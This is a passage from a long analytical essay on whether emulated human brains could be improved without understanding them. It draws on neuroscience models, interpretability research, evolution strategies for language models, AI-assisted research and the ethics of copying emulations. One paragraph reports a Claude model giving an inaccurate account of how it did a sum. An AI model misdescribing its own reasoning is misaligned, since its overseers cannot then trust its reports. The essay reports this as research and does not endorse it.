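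The ten-hour search is feasible, but it involves so many experiments that about 215,000 groups would seem to matter by chance. Testing those again would take a quarter of an hour and leave about 5,400 false alarms, and a third round would leave about 130. She would also have to exclude groups that matter for reasons unrelated to how she notices faults. Without her visual cortex, for example, she would miss the fault because she couldn't see the diagram. She could have each altered copy read the labels aloud, and keep only the groups that affect noticing the fault but not reading. Finally, she could silence the cells in each remaining group one at a time, which would take 40 seconds per group.

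No neuroscientist can do anything like this with a person. After a day or two, the engineer would have a list of cells that help her notice this fault. But she would have missed any cells that back each other up, since silencing just one of them changes nothing, and testing all the pairs would take far too long. She also wouldn't know what the cells on her list do.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

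In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a similar experiment on a chip that people already understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope, traced all 3,510 transistors and their connections, and written a simulator good enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording could record everything and remove any part. They also knew what a good explanation would look like, because computer science students learn how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers to the circuits that add or store them.

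They removed transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the rest stopped only one or two games, so a researcher who knew nothing about computers might have wrongly concluded that some transistors were specific to a particular game, such as a "Donkey Kong transistor". In fact, the transistors carry out simple steps such as adding binary digits, and a game fails if it needs the missing step while starting up.

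Jonas and Kording tried several other standard methods from neuroscience. They found five transistors that switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none had anything directly to do with brightness. A statistical test for influence between regions found some real links and missed others. Another method, which summarises the activity of the whole chip as a few patterns, picked out the clock signal and the signal for reading and writing memory. Those signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip computes.

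The chip should be easier to understand than a brain in most respects. It behaves the same way every time and has one type of transistor, whereas the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. Jonas and Kording conclude that unlimited data would not be enough for understanding, though they warn against generalising from chips to brains.

Jonas and Kording applied a fixed list of methods to a chip that was starting up a game, and did not use what they found to design the next experiment. They say that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been doing the same sum over and over. Neuroscientists can rarely get a brain to do only one thing, but an emulated engineer could run a small patch of her cortex alone and feed it whatever signals she liked. A list of necessary parts is not an explanation, but an investigator who keeps choosing new experiments might get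 much further than Jonas and Kording did.

### What the worm's wiring leaves out

People who doubt that a wiring map will explain a brain often mention the roundworm *C. elegans*. Researchers published a map of its 302 neurons in 1986, although *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that the map had a major gap among the neurons of the ventral nerve cord. Forty years later, nobody can reliably use the map to predict how the worm's neurons will respond.

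In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how bad such predictions are. They held 113 worms still, used light to activate one neuron every 30 seconds, and recorded the others. The results cover 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all the pairs in the head. In 6 per cent of these pairs, activating the first neuron reliably affected the second.

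The team then simulated the same experiment from the wiring map. Pairs predicted to respond strongly did respond more than others on average. But the simulation predicted the size of the responses less accurately than guessing the average for every pair. Choosing the strength and sign of each connection to fit the measurements helped, but agreement was still poor.

Part of the trouble was that worm neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid, which a map of synapses doesn't show. In mutant worms that lack much of this signalling, the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better. Newer models have not fully dealt with the problem. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* groups the worm's neurons by simulating its wiring, and its groups differ from those found in the measured responses. The paper points out that its simulation has no signalling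 outside synapses. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* covers only a core set of neurons that control movement, and compares their simulated responses with the measured ones.

This is discouraging for anyone trying to build an emulation from a wiring map, but much less so for an emulation that already works. A working emulation would have to include the drifting chemicals, or whatever else turned out to matter, because otherwise it wouldn't behave like the person. The worm is hard to predict partly because researchers lack facts about it, and the engineer would have the same kinds of facts about herself.

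She could also repeat Randi and colleagues' experiment on her own brain. Activating each neuron in turn and watching for 30 seconds would take a million copies of her about a month. The responses would be worth measuring, because in the worm they predicted the brain's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. But a table covering every pair of human neurons would have 7 × 10^21 entries and, at one byte each, would be nearly a million times as large as the brain data she was trying to understand. It would also describe her brain in only one state, and the worms' responses varied between trials, sometimes in sign.

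### Explanations found in flies

Researchers have had more success with the fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment on the Berkeley fly model that was much like the engineer's. They switched on the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, found the 200 neurons that responded most, and silenced these one at a time to see whether the motor neuron for the proboscis fired less. They also activated each of the 200 alone. They identified 47 neurons that could trigger the motor neuron, of which 14 were also needed for its normal response to sugar.

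Researchers could test 164 of the model's predictions against living flies, and 91 per cent were right. That figure slightly overstates the model's predictive skill, because the largest set of tests involved 106 types of neuron, only 14 of which made real flies extend their proboscis. Guessing "no effect" every time would have scored 87 per cent on that set. The model scored 95 per cent on it and 84 per cent on the remaining tests.

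Some of the model's correct predictions were surprising. In the model, one group of taste neurons suppressed feeding, although researchers had thought these neurons attracted flies to food. When the team activated them in real flies, the flies were less likely to extend their proboscis to a weak sugar solution.

Shiu and colleagues also used their model to explain why two groups of neurons with similar connections have different effects. Both groups are touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae that connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, the first group activated the grooming neuron strongly and the second barely did, and recordings from living flies showed the same difference. The team found three neurons, probably inhibitory, that the second group excites and that also connect to the grooming neuron. When they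 silenced those three in the model, the second group could activate the grooming neuron. Nobody had yet tested this last step in a real fly, but it shows how someone can use a map of neurons and their connections to work out what the neurons do.

Other researchers have since used the model in the same way. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a companion study that used it to find separate circuits that stop a walking fly in different situations. *From perception to valence* used the model in a study of two neurons that make sweetness attractive.

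The model was often wrong about inhibitory neurons. All its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model was also wrong about a neuron that probably releases the kind of drifting chemicals that caused problems in the worm. A working emulation would include background activity and, if the chemicals matter, those too.

### Knowing what a circuit is for

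It helps a great deal to know what a circuit does. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They took the connections among 45,669 neurons from wiring maps, but nobody had measured another 734 numbers the model needed, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds. Without using any recordings of neural activity, they set those numbers by machine learning, training the model to detect motion in video clips.

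The trained models nevertheless matched the recordings in 26 earlier studies well. Some visual neurons respond mainly when things get brighter, and others when they get darker. The ten best models together correctly predicted this preference for all 32 cell types where it was known. They also correctly identified the neurons that first respond to the direction of movement. Predicting both properties well required the detailed wiring and the circuit's purpose. With the same wiring but random values for the 734 numbers, the models still got brightness right but did poorly on direction. Training didn't help much when the models had only a coarse wiring map.

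An emulated engineer would already have the numbers that nobody has measured today, because the emulation could not run without them. She might still not know what a given part of her brain is for. Researchers know roughly what the visual system is for, but they cannot say what task a particular patch of frontal cortex performs when an engineer judges that a design is too complicated. She would have to guess what the task is and then test her guess.

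Wiring can sometimes suggest what neurons do. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) inferred from their connections alone that six types of fly neuron help the fly see shapes by detecting the orientation of edges. His predictions were untested at publication. He also knew that the neurons were in the visual system, and neuroscientists have studied orientation detectors in other animals for decades. In a less familiar part of the brain, he would have had much less prior knowledge to guide him.

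### Two experiments from 2026

Most of the fly studies so far deal with one circuit at a time. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, modelled the fly's brain and nerve cord together, 172,433 neurons in all, without tuning any of the model's settings. They chose 15 pathways with known functions and wrote down in advance what would count as success. Seven passed, and the failures were informative. In one, the signal to jump did not reach the jumping muscle's motor neuron because the wiring map leaves out electrical connections. The signal got through once the team added one by hand.

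The team also connected the model to a simulated body, with fixed rules for how smells reach the brain and how motor neurons move the legs. The simulated fly got past obstacles to reach 95 per cent of odour sources, but only 18 per cent when the wiring was scrambled. This success does not show that everything inside was correct, because when the team stimulated a neuron that makes real flies turn towards one side, the simulated fly turned the opposite way.

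Its sense of smell was also abnormal. Any odour activated 68 per cent of the neurons in the fly's centre for learning about smells, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly. Minnick and colleagues suspected one class of excitatory neurons, and silenced its eleven types one at a time. Silencing the largest type lowered the figure to 50 per cent, while silencing any of the others hardly changed it. If these separate effects simply added up, silencing all eleven would have left 40 per cent active, but it left 3 per cent. The weakness in the engineer's ten-hour search is that cells that seem unimportant one at a time can be very important together. The team discovered this because they had a reason to test these cells as a group.

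Another mistake is to assume that a simulation works because of the part of its design one finds interesting. Simulations of the fly's nerve cord produce a walking rhythm, which earlier researchers had traced to a circuit of three neurons. *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two real wiring maps with rewired versions that kept general features, such as how many connections each neuron has. Many of the rewired networks were at least as rhythmic as the real ones, but opposing leg muscles alternated more reliably in the real networks than in any of the rewired ones.

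Guan and colleagues then worked out why. In the real wiring, neurons that excite one muscle's motor neurons tend to inhibit those of the opposing muscle, usually through a neuron in between. Charles Sherrington described this arrangement, called reciprocal innervation, more than a century ago. When they swapped inputs between the motor neurons of opposing muscles, keeping the strength of each neuron's inputs nearly the same, the muscles stopped taking turns but the rhythm continued. The result in one of the two maps met every condition they had set in advance, while the result in the other was similar but missed some.

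A single sentence about reciprocal innervation therefore describes an important fact about a network of more than 10,000 neurons and hundreds of thousands of connections. If human thought depends on principles as simple as this, emulations could probably find many of them. But Sherrington's idea was already available, and what leg muscles ought to do is easy to see. Jonas and Kording make the related point that if the brain is simple, somebody may guess the right theory of the whole brain and confirm it by experiment, but if it isn't, guessing and testing may never produce one.

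### Artificial networks with nothing hidden

Artificial neural networks provide a better test of whether complete access leads to understanding. They learn their connections from experience, as brains partly do, and researchers can read every connection, record every unit and rerun any moment exactly. In 2017 Jonas and Kording wrote that the more complex networks were "still completely opaque", which is no longer quite true.

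In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which it had used on one of its Claude language models. A single unit in such a model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, like a connection in a Hopfield network. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the model. The second network has far more units, but only a few are active at any time, and many correspond to something people can name, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city. For a given question, the researchers diagrammed which units influenced which, then checked the diagram by altering the corresponding activity in the original model.

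When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the diagram showed that the model first got from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the activity for Texas with that for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is the same kind of experiment as silencing a neuron, but far more informative, because the researchers knew what they were changing.

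The researchers also asked the model to add 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. That explanation was wrong, and an emulated engineer's explanation of their own thinking might be wrong too.

The diagrams left a lot unexplained. They gave the researchers a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the questions they tried. When the imitation network replaced the parts it imitated, it chose the same next word as the original only about half the time. The researchers also took as given which earlier words the model attended to, so the method didn't explain why it attended to those words. Even in the successful cases, the diagrams captured only part of the computation, and a person needed several hours to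 understand how the model handled a prompt of a few dozen words.

A brain would be harder to understand than a language model in some ways. Training the imitation network requires a huge number of examples of the original at work, which are easy to collect from a language model but would take an emulation a lot of subjective time to produce. Neurons also act over time and change their connections as they learn, whereas a language model's connections stay fixed while it answers. But in one afternoon, a million emulated researchers could each spend several hours studying a different moment of a brain's activity. Neuroscience has been slow largely because of limited access to brains and a shortage of skilled labour, and emulation would remove both limits.

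Premise 3 is therefore doubtful as a forecast about emulations, although it describes the past well. Emulations would probably understand many particular circuits within a few years, and perhaps much sooner if they ran at high speed. They might still not understand intelligence in general, because a million good explanations of single moments of brain activity might not add up to a theory of why one engineer has better ideas than another.

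### How much understanding is enough?

An engineer might not need a general theory of the brain. She could learn where to make changes by understanding one circuit, and that would make trial and error far more efficient.

Suppose she learns that a certain ability depends mainly on a circuit with a million synapses. With the simple (1+1) search described earlier, getting halfway to the best combination of synapse strengths would take about 1.4 million good steps, compared with hundreds of trillions for the whole brain. This would improve only one ability, and only as far as that circuit allows, but the search would be possible.

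Knowing which edits to avoid would help less than knowing which to try. In the earlier example, the best of a million randomly edited copies gains about 0.9 points. If a partial theory let her reject nine out of ten harmful edits without losing any good ones, it would be like testing ten million copies, and the best copy would gain only about 1.3 points. Gentler edits added a full point in the same example.

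Minnick and colleagues' model of a fly's sense of smell is an encouraging example. When they multiplied the strength of one class of connections by 0.15, a typical odour activated about 7 per cent of the learning centre's neurons, as in a real fly. They corrected the model, which has 11.75 million connections, by adjusting one number, without a theory of how the fly thinks. However, they knew what figure to aim for because other researchers had measured it in living flies. An engineer trying to go beyond the best human brains has no such target, so she would still need long tests of ability.

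A partial theory could also help her anticipate side effects. She could look for the drawback that kept an improvement from evolving, which people can often only guess at in a living brain. Suppose the engineer finds that inhibition in a small circuit limits how many things she can keep in mind at once. She could weaken the inhibition in a copy and follow what happens, cell by cell. If the circuit used more energy but otherwise worked well, the drawback that kept the improvement from evolving would no longer matter to her, and she could go on to longer tests. If activity began to spread as it does in an epileptic seizure, she would know why the improvement hadn't evolved.

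## What does the improvement of artificial neural networks show?

Engineers have made artificial neural networks much better without being able to explain most of what happens inside them. Nobody would expect this from the opacity argument, and few people expected it when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008. Yudkowsky contrasted emulations with AI that people would design, whose code its makers could read and the AI could rewrite. *Tracing the steps*, a commentary on their 2011 debate, reports that he thought an AI rewriting its own source code would be the fastest form of intelligence explosion. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he jokingly called his institute the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosion". Compared with such an AI, a brain looked unusually hard to improve.

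The developers of today's leading AI systems write the code that trains and runs their language models, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine a model's answers, and interpretability researchers can explain only part of what those numbers do. The developers' code is like the emulator program, and the numbers are like the brain data.

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose from 137 in September 2024 to 162 by June 2026, or 14 points a year. Some of the rise comes from models spending longer on each question, but much of it is a gain in quality.

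So premise 2, that improving the quality of thinking requires understanding how it works, is false as a general claim about opaque systems. Defending it for emulations specifically requires explaining how a brain differs from a trained network.

### What developers can change

Developers usually improve a language model by changing the training process and running it again, and they discard the new network if it is worse. They rarely do it by finding and correcting faulty connections.

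| Developers' choice | For a trained network | For an emulated adult |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Redesign it and train again | Alter wiring that her skills already depend on |
| Training data | Select trillions of words | Choose only what she studies from now on |
| Objective | Decide which answers training rewards | Work with the motives and learning rules she arrived with |
| Scale | Train a larger network from the start | Add neurons to a cortex that has already organised itself |
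| Starting again | Return to a blank network | Return to the scan, but not to her childhood |

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* attributes the progress of leading models partly to more computing power for training and partly to better software. With better software, training a network to a given level of ability takes about a sixth as much computing power each year as it did the year before. An emulation cannot benefit from either in the same way, because its training finished before the scan.

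Premise 2 therefore holds only in a weaker form: to make a mind think better, engineers need either to understand it or to control the process that produces it.

Engineers could get that control over emulations by growing brains in software, or by starting from an infant's scan, and then raising the child. Leaving aside whether anyone should do this, a 25-year upbringing would take 3,000 years at the speed of the Fudan University simulation. At a thousand times human speed it would take nine days, so ten generations of changes would take about three months. Each child would use as much computing power as a thousand emulations running at human speed, and her surroundings and teachers would have to run as fast as she did.

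If fast emulations are cheap, the difference between brains and trained networks becomes much smaller. Engineers could also test ideas on small brains first, as AI developers do with small networks. A mouse grows up in about two months, so an emulated mouse running a thousand times faster would take under an hour and a half. But a change that helps a mouse might only give it something people already have, as the transplanted human glia did.

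### Improving a network after training

Some recent progress has come from training already capable networks further. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began to grow 90 per cent faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which a network attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results.

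This looks encouraging for emulations, which also start out as finished networks, but they may have less to gain. Language models may have gained so much because they were learning habits that educated adults already have. An emulated engineer would already know, from years of attempting problems and learning from the results, how to work step by step, check her answers and go back after a mistake.

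The training methods themselves might still work on an emulation. AI developers mostly use gradient descent. They calculate how a small change to each setting would affect the error $L$, then move every setting a little in the direction that reduces it:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_t}$$

$\theta$ stands for all the settings and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. A procedure called backpropagation finds all these slopes at once by working backwards from the error. It takes only a few times as much computation as running the network, no matter how many settings there are.

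Backpropagation needs a differentiable simulator, one in which every step has a slope to calculate. In the simplest spiking models, a neuron either fires or doesn't, so strengthening a connection slightly usually changes nothing but occasionally adds a whole spike. Programmers get around this by treating the threshold as if it were smooth. Detailed models avoid the problem because their voltage changes continuously.

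Neuroscientists have begun to use such simulators. In *Efficient optimization of ODE neuron models using gradient descent* (2024), Jones and Kording applied the method to neuron models written as differential equations. In 2025, Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues published Jaxley, a differentiable simulator for training detailed neuron models on a large scale (cited in *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs*, 2026). *Learning Biophysical Models of Large-Scale Multineuronal Data to Enable Precise Neurostimulation* (2026) fits such models to recordings from many neurons.

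Training a model to match recordings of brain activity makes it more like a real brain, which would help people build an emulation. To improve an emulation, they would have to train it on tasks instead, as Lappalainen and colleagues did with a model of a fly circuit whose purpose they already knew.

Gradient descent would have more trouble with a long train of thought. The effect of a change now on activity later is the product of its effects at every step in between:

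$$\frac{\partial x(T)}{\partial x(0)} = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} f'(x(t))$$

In the case of a single number $x$, suppose each millisecond multiplies a small disturbance by 1.01. After a tenth of a second it has grown 2.7 times, but after ten seconds it has grown about 10^43 times, and the slope is no longer useful for finding changes that would help. Designers of artificial networks choose architectures that keep these factors close to 1. Nobody chose the brain's architecture for that purpose, and brains are probably chaotic. Gradient descent might therefore improve how an emulation recognises an object at a glance, but it would probably fail if the score depended on an hour's thought about a design.

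### Thirty copies at a time

Evolution strategies, which combine the scores of many randomly altered copies, need no slopes. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed that they can work on networks with billions of settings, which most researchers had until recently assumed was hopeless. The team altered every setting at random in seven finished language models, which had between half a billion and eight billion settings, using just 30 copies per round. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies on far smaller networks.

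The models had to solve Countdown puzzles, which involve combining given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. For example, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 makes 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each model solved. The reinforcement learning column shows the best result from two standard methods, which the team tuned separately for each model.

| Model | Before | After reinforcement learning | After evolution strategies |
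|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies raised the score by 36.4 percentage points on average, compared with 17.9 and about 21 for the two reinforcement learning methods. All the methods used the same number of scored answers.

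If all seven billion settings of a model mattered equally, the simple (1+1) search would need about ten billion good steps to get halfway to the best combination. But Qiu and colleagues trained a model of that size to give shorter answers in only 1,000 rounds of 30 copies. They don't know why so few copies suffice, but suspect that only a few independent ways of changing a model matter for any one task. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites direct evidence for this from Liang and colleagues. Gan and Isola mention that Morris and colleagues taught a model mathematical reasoning by adjusting only 13 numbers.

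If brains resemble artificial neural networks in this respect, the number of synapses alone would not prevent blind modification from improving an emulated engineer at a particular task. If each test lasted one subjective day, 1,000 rounds would take less than three years at human speed and require only 30 copies at a time.

Evolution strategies can also improve abilities that are hard to train in other ways. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses them to improve a model's knowledge of its own knowledge. The score depends on how the model's answer to a question relates to its separate answer about what it knows. An engineer who was better at judging which of her conclusions to distrust would be more useful than one who only solved puzzles faster.

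### Why general ability is harder to raise

The gains on Countdown were large partly because the models could already do arithmetic. They needed to learn to apply it to these puzzles. Training that brings out an existing ability can work quickly, but that doesn't show the same method could create a new one.

Gan and Isola demonstrated the difference with small networks that predict how a curve continues. Random changes to an untrained network hardly affected its predictions. After they trained a network on many kinds of curve, such as waves, straight lines and square steps, random changes made it continue a test line in many different ways, some nearly right. A network trained only on straight lines was already so accurate that random changes couldn't help. Random changes seemed to work by selecting among patterns that the network had already learned.

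They found something similar in language models. Random changes did nothing for untrained networks of any size and little for small trained ones, but often helped larger trained ones. Much of the improvement was superficial. On school maths problems, one model gained 19 percentage points from putting its answers in the required format and 12 from getting more of them right. The gains also levelled off as the team tried more changes or used larger models.

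Improving a model may not require changing its network. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* compares several ways of improving a model that solved 63.3 per cent of a set of harder maths problems. Taking a majority vote among varied answers from the unchanged model raised this to 77.7 per cent. Choosing the best of thousands of randomly altered networks and taking a vote among them gave 80.7 per cent. A vote among copies of the unchanged model, each randomly biased towards some words over others, gave 81.3 per cent.

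A company could use voting to reduce an emulated engineer's mistakes without understanding or changing her brain. It could give fifty copies of her the same problem on different simulated days and take the most common answer. But if none of the copies could find a solution, voting would not produce one.

Random search also does worse when few changes have the desired effect. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tried 300 random changes on each of 18 language models. The search found changes that improved school maths in 12 of the models, but it found no improvements in any model for the three behaviours that depended on the narrowest range of changes.

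General ability is difficult for a further reason. Suppose training has brought a network to the best possible average score on $K$ tasks. At that point no small change improves the average, so the slopes of the individual scores $S_k$ must cancel:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial \theta} = 0$$

If there are ten tasks, a small edit that raises one score by nine points must lower the other nine scores by about nine points in total. Edits that make the network a specialist are easy to find, but no small edit makes it better overall. Real training stops before this point, which leaves some room for general gains. Evolution may have left some too, especially since it did not select people for engineering. Still, the calculation suggests that blind modification would turn an emulation into a narrower expert much more easily than into a better thinker.

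The losses may be larger than this. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also trained models on Countdown with 30 copies per round, and found that they got steadily worse at a skill they already had. The models' settings drifted about a thousand times as far as with a standard reinforcement learning method. By contrast, Qiu and colleagues' experiment on shorter answers had found that evolution strategies changed the model's behaviour less than reinforcement learning did. That experiment measured how far the answers strayed from the original model's, and the 2026 paper tracked only one earlier skill, so neither shows how much a model forgets in general.

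The drift plausibly occurs because thirty scores give almost no information about most of a model's billions of settings, so each round adds random noise to them. The noise may not affect Countdown, but it accumulates, and some other skill may depend on those settings. In an emulated engineer, the noise could damage the synapses that hold her memories of her family, and a test of engineering would not reveal it.

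### AI that helps to build AI

Language models have begun to help improve their successors. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates closely on more than 90 per cent of the work, but does none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's busiest internal platform at any one time.

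Anthropic measured all this itself. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, says the company compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude then researched how people and AI had carried them out, and separate Claude models judged how much of the work AI had done. The ratings may therefore overstate Claude's contribution.

Research has not sped up in proportion. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). This is also the company's own judgement, and staff surveys on this subject give poorly calibrated answers, according to research cited in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated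 R&D" section* (2026), an outside review of an earlier risk report. METR, which evaluates AI systems, also warns that research could accelerate substantially before AI can do all of it.

Unsurprisingly, so much help from AI has not doubled the pace of research. If the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

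Emulated engineers could remove that bottleneck, since they could review code as well as the people they came from, but they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. Claude helps people train new networks, each of which can be better than the last. Emulated engineers could do the same for ordinary AI. The difference that matters most for the opacity argument is that training a better AI would not improve the engineers' own brains.

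## Would copies consent to the experiments, and would the law allow them?

In the earlier example of a million random edits to an emulated engineer, all but about 32 left the copy worse off. If emulations count as people, a company that ran ten such rounds would create and delete about ten million people to improve one engineer.

Moral and legal objections could slow improvement even if the method works, by leaving too few trials. If the law allowed only 1,000 copies in that example, probably none of them would be improved. Evolution strategies use far fewer copies at once, but 1,000 rounds of 30 would still mean creating 30,000 people and deleting almost all of them.

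### Torture, murder and volunteers

In the 2008 debate, Hanson described how firms would cut corners on emulations. Yudkowsky replied that an economist should at least mention when a corporate plan involves "torture and murder". He accepted that predicting something is not the same as recommending it, but pointed out that people and governments often try to avoid what their era considers very wrong, so the objection also bears on the forecast.

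Hanson answered that he did not find it obviously unethical to experiment on "a willing em volunteer (or on yourself)". He added that he had not assumed emulations would be slaves and that he preferred free ones.

Because the company can copy its volunteer, it needs only one. Suppose one engineer in 10,000 would sincerely agree to let a company alter and delete copies of her. Among a million engineers, about a hundred would agree. If willingness is unrelated to ability, the best of the hundred would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average engineer, compared with 4.9 for the best of the whole million. A company that insisted on consent would therefore start with a less able engineer, but it could still run the experiments.

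However, the volunteer consents before any edits are made. Her copy wakes up remembering the agreement, but an edit may then leave the copy terrified or deluded. A patient can withdraw from a drug trial, but if a copy withdraws, the company must either keep running her on hardware it wanted for the next round, or pause her and store the file. Sandberg raised this problem in a talk covered by io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*. He said emulations might have rights and yet lead lives not worth living, or be unable to express their wishes, and he asked whether to switch such an emulation off or store it indefinitely.

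Storing a million full copies would take eight billion terabytes, based on Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for one brain. The company could save nearly all of that space by keeping only the original and a record of each copy's edit, inputs and random numbers, then rerunning the experiment if it wanted a particular copy back. But that copy would have to live through the experiment again. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. If so, the rerun would double whatever she had suffered.

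### Copies who accept deletion

Shulman expected that some emulations would not object to being deleted. He called a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if each member would sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims.

Shulman thought that some people already hold views that would lead them to accept being deleted and replaced by a saved copy. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as memories and intentions that carry over from one day to the next. Someone who agrees might think that being replaced by a copy saved the night before is no worse than waking up after a drunken evening with no memory of it. A 2009 survey asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer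 thought that she dies. Shulman noted that the survey asked only about a person's successor, not about copies living side by side.

People with a more ordinary view of survival might also consent to the experiments. A soldier who would die for her country once might do it a hundred million times if other copies could continue her projects. An emulation who cares equally about two future copies of herself has a reason to train them to care equally about each other.

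Competition would then favour such groups. If anyone can copy workers, wages should fall until they barely cover the rent on the hardware. A family of copies who produced 10 per cent more could pay 10 per cent more rent, pricing out everyone else who relied on wages. Copies who accept deletion can do more work by always starting from a rested state, and can run far more experiments on themselves. They can also keep the gains from their discoveries. An improved emulation who copied herself without limit would drive down her own wages, and patents would be hard to enforce when a firm could avoid most of its costs by pirating one good worker. Members of a superorganism could agree to limit their copying.

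A government could forbid all this, but Shulman thought that rivalry between countries would undermine the ban. He considered it possible that emulation economies would double in size within weeks. If two countries started with equal economies, and the one that allowed the experiments doubled every month while the other doubled every two months, the first economy would be 64 times as large after a year. He also gave the example of a surprise attack that would destroy the enemy but lead to retaliation that killed 90 per cent of the attackers. Ordinary people would see those deaths as a catastrophe, but a superorganism would see them as much like its routine daily deletions, because it could replace its dead from saved copies as soon as it had rebuilt the hardware.

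### Hanson's reply

Hanson thought Shulman had greatly overestimated how large such groups would become. In his blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, he pointed out that evolution and business both produce strong loyalty within a body or a team, but much less within a species or a nation. Coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but shared values are only one way to achieve it, and people with identical values can still coordinate badly.

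He also doubted that copies could easily keep their values the same. He took Shulman to be imagining values as a small file that every part of a large mind could use, but values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind. If so, copies who adapt to different jobs may come to want different things, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. The opacity argument supports Hanson here, because nobody could look up an emulation's values in her brain data.

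Starting every copy from one template avoids the problem, but Hanson thought it would greatly reduce innovation. What a thousand copies have learned in a thousand jobs may be hard to merge, and the template that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. This objection is stronger for learned skills than for edits, because evolution strategies can combine small random changes, while ten years of separate experience would produce much larger ones.

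A company could instead look for unusually devoted people, or try to make its emulations more devoted. Hanson replied that genes and culture have been adapting human minds to loyal teamwork for a very long time, so increasing devotion further would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

Above all, he thought that contracts and property rights would provide most of the same gains. Before copying, an emulation could agree that each copy will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay to keep running. This would select somewhat for people who accept such terms peacefully, but much less than a superorganism would require. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop other people's copies from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same law within a family of copies would take little extra effort.

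Hanson conceded that workers in one range of jobs would probably all be copies of the same highly trained emulation, and so would cooperate a bit better. He expected organisations somewhat larger than today's. Shulman expected superorganisms to dominate any unregulated market, and thought they could perhaps join into a single world authority.

Both expect plenty of copies who would accept an early end, which matters more for the pace of improvement than this disagreement does. But Hanson's contract suits ordinary work better than experiments, because a copy who agreed to stop when her money ran out can understand that it has run out. An experiment may require an edited copy to stop because she scored badly on a test, after the edit has left her unable to understand why she agreed.

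### Where consent falls short

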